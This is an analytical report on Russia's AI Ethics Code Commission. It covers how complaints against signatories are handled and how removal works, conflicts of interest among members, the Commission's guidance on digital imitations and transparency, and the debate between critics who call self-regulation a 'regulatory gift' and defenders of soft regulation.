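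Officers' names are also hard to find, although the Commission's rules make them part of the public register. The first entries in an older list of signatories on the AI Alliance's site give only organisations, including Sberbank, Yandex and VK. In April 2026 the Alliance's ethics site described the Commission's members by their jobs and did not identify any of them as an ethics officer. Some members may well be their employers' ethics officers, and large companies may name theirs in their own reports.

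On the form for joining the Code on an earlier version of the AI Alliance's site, applicants gave the details of an "authorized representative", which may be another translation of the officer's title. On the April 2026 form, they gave a contact person instead. The difference may be only in translation, but an organisation could fill in the newer form without deciding who would monitor its AI systems.

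It is also unclear how senior the officers usually are. The template requires them to be sufficiently qualified but doesn't define what that means, and it doesn't require them to be senior managers. At a large bank, the officer could be a compliance manager with a staff, since the template allows officers to work through subordinates. At a small software firm, the officer could be the founder, who would then monitor their own decisions.

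No signatory is publicly known to have adopted the model rules for ethics officers, with or without changes. Some may have done so in internal documents, which companies seldom publish. Because an officer's right to report their employer comes from these rules, outsiders cannot tell how many officers have it.

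## How questions, complaints and alleged breaches are handled

Anyone can write to the Commission, even people with no connection to a signatory. Officers have little protection if they report their employers, so the Commission would have to learn about much bad practice from outsiders.

The Commission invites questions and complaints. It can answer questions about the Code's requirements in general terms, without naming anyone. Complaints may concern a particular use of AI by a signatory or by anyone else. A finding that a signatory has broken the Code requires a decision by the Commission, and the signatory can then be removed from the register under the Commission's rules. No published procedure explains how a complaint leads to such a finding.

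### The request form and the published answers

In April 2026 the AI Alliance's ethics site had a form for questions about the ethical use of AI and reports of unethical use. The Alliance promised to review and answer messages, and to publish the most important and frequent questions with their answers. It set no deadline and did not say who reviews the messages or whether the Commission contacts the company concerned.

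The Commission's rules, which date from May 2022, do not mention the form or complaints from the public. The Alliance, as secretariat, probably reads the messages first, but the rules do not require it to pass complaints on to the members.

The page had two published answers. One is about whether people should always know that they are interacting with AI. The Commission considers disclosure desirable because it encourages trust in the system, but opposes a universal requirement because in many situations disclosure may be unjustified or the use of AI already obvious. The other answer treats search engines and generative AI as complementary and advises people to verify what they find and look for primary sources.

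The AI Alliance's *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (2024) also contains both questions, with a nearly identical answer on disclosure. The Commission may have chosen the questions because members of the public kept asking them, or it may have copied them from the White Paper, so they are not evidence that anyone has used the form.

The White Paper gives more detailed advice on disclosure. Developers should tell people that they are dealing with AI when it affects their rights or critical areas of their lives, and should let them end the interaction. A system should not pass itself off as human, and it should answer honestly if a user asks whether it is one. Navigation apps don't need to tell users that they use AI, because users care only whether the route is good.

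The White Paper also treats disclosing the use of AI as undesirable in some cases where it could make people distrust a useful service, such as medical appointments. This is hard to reconcile with its advice on critical areas of life, which surely include health. Patients who would avoid the service if they knew it used AI also have the most reason to want to know.

### General guidance

The White Paper covers 42 questions, including mass video surveillance, AI judges and whether an AI should apologise publicly for offending someone. A typical entry has a short answer, recommendations, a summary of research and expert comments. The editors offer the book as a starting point for discussion and do not claim to have definitive answers. A complainant could quote it to the Commission but not rely on it as a rule.

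The White Paper's entry on self-driving cars follows recommendations that the Commission first released in 2023. They concern the "trolley problem", a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The Commission answers there that all lives are equally valuable, so programmers do not face a choice about whose life is worth more. Cars should follow the traffic rules, cause the least harm, and break a rule only when absolutely necessary to avoid a collision.

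The recommendations also rule out car software that makes an ethical assessment of harm or chooses between ways of minimising it. But if a collision is unavoidable, a car can hardly cause the least harm without comparing the options. The Commission may mean only that software should not rank people by their worth, which would be sensible, but the wording goes further. All four experts quoted in the entry work on developing self-driving vehicles.

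The transparency recommendations of November 2023 would be more useful to a complainant, because they identify specific conduct as unethical. Under them, developers should not deliberately make it hard for consumers to discover flaws in the training data or algorithms, or hide poor results on public datasets. Developers also should not charge customers a penalty for leaving a contract after a first stage of work shows that the system poses high safety risks. A business customer could check a contract against that last provision quite easily.

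All the transparency recommendations are optional, so a company that ignores them has not necessarily broken the Code. Developers may also withhold information to protect commercial secrets.

### Digital imitations as an example

The Commission published its recommendations on digital imitations of living, dead and non-existent people in April 2024. Six of the 12 authors worked for MTS, Sberbank or Yandex. The document defines a digital imitation as the result of using AI to model a person's appearance, voice or other unique characteristics, including how they communicate or make decisions. The result may be a video, a chatbot, a voice assistant or a hologram.

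The Commission adopted this single term partly because it thought the mix of "digital twins", "avatars" and "deepfakes" caused confusion and unfounded fears that could hold back a promising technology.

The recommendations rest on five principles: respect for human dignity and autonomy, confidentiality of personal data, consent, disclosure, and the preservation of social skills. A living person must give explicit consent, understanding the purposes, audience and conditions of use. Anyone showing an imitation should label it clearly throughout, for example with a watermark, a legible caption or a sound. Developers of AI companions should not deliberately make users dependent, and should warn users that they may become attached.

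Public use of an imitation of a dead person requires consent that the person gave while alive. Relatives and friends may create an imitation for private use without that consent, as their own ethical choice. Public imitations of historically or culturally significant people are acceptable if they concern the person's publicly significant work.

The White Paper changed this position later the same year. Its recommendation on imitations of the dead calls only for the consent of relatives. It mentions consent given in life when describing Chinese companies that "resurrect" people, which it says legally need either that consent or the relatives'. Suppose a studio wants to cast a dead actor who left no instructions but whose children agree. The April recommendations would make this unethical, unless the exception for culturally significant people applied, while the White Paper would allow it.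 The White Paper cites the April document without explaining the difference, so the outcome of a complaint about the film could depend on which text the Commission used.

The members discussed the psychological risks of imitating the dead and decided by a majority to bring in psychologists. The White Paper puts that majority at 43%, although the rules require more than half of the votes cast. The figure may be a share of all members, including those who did not vote, so the decision could still be valid.

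The April document describes a real dispute much like a complaint the Commission might receive. In 2019 the voice actress Alyona Andronova agreed to read 600 pages of text to train a voice assistant for Tinkoff Bank. According to the recommendations, the recordings were meant only for internal use and for training the assistant. In 2022 she found a synthetic version of her voice in advertisements for pornography, and she sued the bank.

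On this account, the use of her voice went well beyond her consent. The Commission used the case only to illustrate a general problem and expressed no view on the bank's conduct. It may have been right not to judge a dispute that was before a court, and there is no sign that Andronova complained to the Commission. The White Paper's entry on digital imitations omits the lawsuit but quotes a department head from the same bank, by then renamed T-Bank, saying that developers need to take care.

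The document also excludes deepfake fraud, such as a fake video of the banker Oleg Tinkov that directed viewers to a phishing site. The Commission considers such cases a matter for Russian law and cybersecurity, outside its own remit. This is reasonable for crimes that the police can investigate. But if the Commission applied the same reasoning to everything the law covers, it could also turn away complaints about personal data and discrimination.

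### From an alleged breach to removal

An allegation against a signatory may come from the public, an officer or the Commission's own monitoring. Clause 5.1 of its rules allows the Commission to ask the signatory for information, but the Commission cannot compel an answer. The rules do not list refusal as a ground for removal.

If the chair puts the matter on the agenda, the members vote in the usual way and the chair must approve the result. Under clause 2.1.2, the Commission then prepares a proposal for the Supervisory Board to exclude the organisation from the signatories. The secretariat keeps the register and would presumably delete the entry.

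Clause 13.3 makes it unclear whether the Board has to agree before a signatory is removed from the register. Its grounds for removal include a breach of the Code and, separately, a failure, confirmed by the Commission, to meet the Code's requirements. The clause does not explain how these two grounds differ or mention the Board, so one could argue that the Commission's confirmation is enough for the secretariat to remove a signatory.

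The more natural reading is that the Commission establishes the facts and the Board decides on expulsion, since clause 2.1.2 would otherwise have little purpose. But clause 11.1, the main description of the Board in the rules, covers coordination and does not mention expulsion. The Board's powers may be set out in its separate regulation. If only the Board can expel, a proposal from the Commission could wait indefinitely, because there is no public sign that the Board meets.

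The rules also lack most of the protections expected in a disciplinary procedure. They set no deadline for examining an allegation and give neither the complainant nor the company a right to a hearing, although the Commission may invite either to a meeting as a non-voting participant. The secretariat must notify "interested persons", which seems to include an accused company, of the agenda at least five working days ahead.

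The secretariat has five working days after a decision to inform the members and those who must carry it out. It has no duty to tell the complainant or publish the reasons, and the company has no right of appeal. Because the register is public, outsiders could see that a company was no longer listed, but not whether it had broken the Code, closed or left by choice.

Removal from the register is the only formal penalty, as the rules don't provide for warnings, suspensions or orders to correct a breach. Removal is too severe for most small breaches, and the Commission has good reason to avoid it. A company that expects to lose can also apply to leave the register before the case is decided. The rules don't keep the case open after the company leaves or prevent it from applying again.

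### The absence of known cases

The Commission is not publicly known to have decided a complaint, found a breach or expelled anyone. In April 2026, headlines on the AI Alliance's ethics site covered signing ceremonies, new guidance and two award ceremonies for AI ethics, but no complaints or removals. In 2025, Global Digital Forum credited the Commission with facilitating discussion of "best and worst practices" but gave no examples of the worst practices.

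It is hard to believe that none of the nearly 1,300 signatories has broken the Code since 2021. More likely, the Commission does not look for breaches systematically or does not disclose what it finds. It may also have settled some complaints privately, and speaking informally to a company's officer could work better than a formal vote. Perhaps few people know about the form.

### A complaint against a member's employer

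Suppose a voice actor records material for a telecoms company's internal assistant and later hears her synthetic voice in another firm's advertisement. The telecoms company has signed the Code, and one of its managers is among the Commission's 22 voting members. She complains through the form.

Her complaint is strong under the recommendations on digital imitations because she did not consent to this use. But those recommendations are voluntary, so the Commission would have to find a breach of the Code's broader principles, such as respect for human autonomy or compliance with the law. The company could also argue that the dispute belongs in court.

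Clause 6.1 of the Commission rules requires members to vote on every agenda item, and the rules contain no recusal clause. If the case reaches the agenda, the manager would therefore have to vote on whether to propose expelling their own employer. Expulsion would also automatically end the manager's membership. Abstaining could have the same effect as voting against, because an abstention might count as a vote cast.

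The manager's vote could decide the matter. If 12 members attend, including the manager, and the other 11 vote six to five for expulsion, the proposal passes without the manager's vote but fails on a tie if the manager votes against it.

The manager could skip the meeting, since a single absence is not a ground for removal, but would then miss the rest of its business. A better solution under the existing rules would be for the chair to put the case to a separate remote vote in which the manager does not take part. This would still be hard to reconcile with the duty to vote, and it would depend on the goodwill of both the manager and the chair.

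A complaint against Sberbank would be even harder to handle. Neznamov, who works there, would approve the agenda, vote on the case and then have to approve the decision. No such complaint is known, and he might well step aside, but the rules do not provide for a substitute. The Alliance's model rules are stricter for ethics officers, requiring them to step down if they have a conflict of interest. The officers' assembly could add a similar clause for Commission members when it next approves the Commission's rules.

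### The "regulatory gift" criticism

*The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2022), the best-known academic criticism of the Russian approach, appeared soon after the Commission began work. Drawing on 50 interviews with Russian policymakers, AI company representatives and academics, Papyshev and Yarime found that large technology companies had strongly influenced the system and had seen a chance to avoid oversight by getting concrete measures removed from the policy.

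Papyshev and Yarime call the resulting unenforceable self-regulation a "regulatory gift" from the government to the industry. They say the government gave it deliberately, to protect the local IT sector from sanctions and because it believed that putting domestic innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public. They warn that the arrangement can harm the public by allowing "ethics washing", in which companies use ethical commitments to appear responsible without changing what they do.

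Interviews are much better evidence of how a policy came about than of how companies behaved afterwards. The article appeared online in December 2022, a little over six months after the Commission was founded, and is best read as an early assessment. It could not cover the White Paper or most of the Commission's guidance.

The state has since added binding rules. A law of 31 July 2023 requires online services that use recommendation algorithms to disclose this, publish information about how the algorithms work and provide an email address for legal correspondence, according to Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*. The Commission's own guidance on these services followed on 19 September, according to the AI Alliance's *The Commission for the Implementation of the Code of Ethics* (2023).

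A July 2024 law covers "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new technology under relaxed rules. Neznamov and colleagues note that participants must insure their liability for harm to people or property, and that if harm occurs, a special commission is to examine the circumstances and issue an opinion. People harmed in these trials therefore have a clearer route to an investigation than people who complain under the Code. The central bank has written its own AI ethics code for financial firms.

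These changes weaken the claim that Russia relies mainly on unenforceable principles, at least for the technologies they cover. They do much less to answer criticism of the Code itself, because the Commission has yet to show publicly that a signatory can face consequences for breaking it. Detailed liability rules were removed from the 2026 AI law before it passed, which also fits the idea of a regulatory gift but does not prove that companies were responsible for the change.

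### The case for soft regulation

The Commission's side defends soft regulation mainly by pointing to the speed of development. According to AI Alliance Russia, speakers at the officers' meeting in July 2024 argued that self-regulation had let the Russian industry develop rapidly, especially compared with countries that regulate AI strictly. The published account gives no figures for this comparison. The speakers also valued the Alliance as a place where business and government could agree on common approaches.

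The 2025 article by Neznamov and colleagues, all three of whom work at Sberbank, makes a more careful case. They favour a hybrid of legislation, ethical principles and technical standards to balance innovation with public protection, and do not argue that ethics can replace law. They also cite surveys in which the share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023. This suggests that the rules did not burden developers much, but it does not show whether they protected anyone else. The article's short passage on the Code describes it as voluntary and non-binding and does not discuss enforcement.

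Some academics outside the Commission also support a gradual approach. In *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025) consider soft law necessary at this stage and warn against imposing rigid legal barriers too early. They write that the Commission monitors compliance with the Code but cite no cases.

Papyshev and Yarime also thought that the government had chosen light rules to help domestic companies innovate. The two sides disagree over whether the public gets enough in return. Speed is a reasonable argument against fining companies or making them wait for approval before a launch. But the Commission could publish the number of complaints it receives, or a short anonymous summary of how it resolved each one, without slowing down developers.
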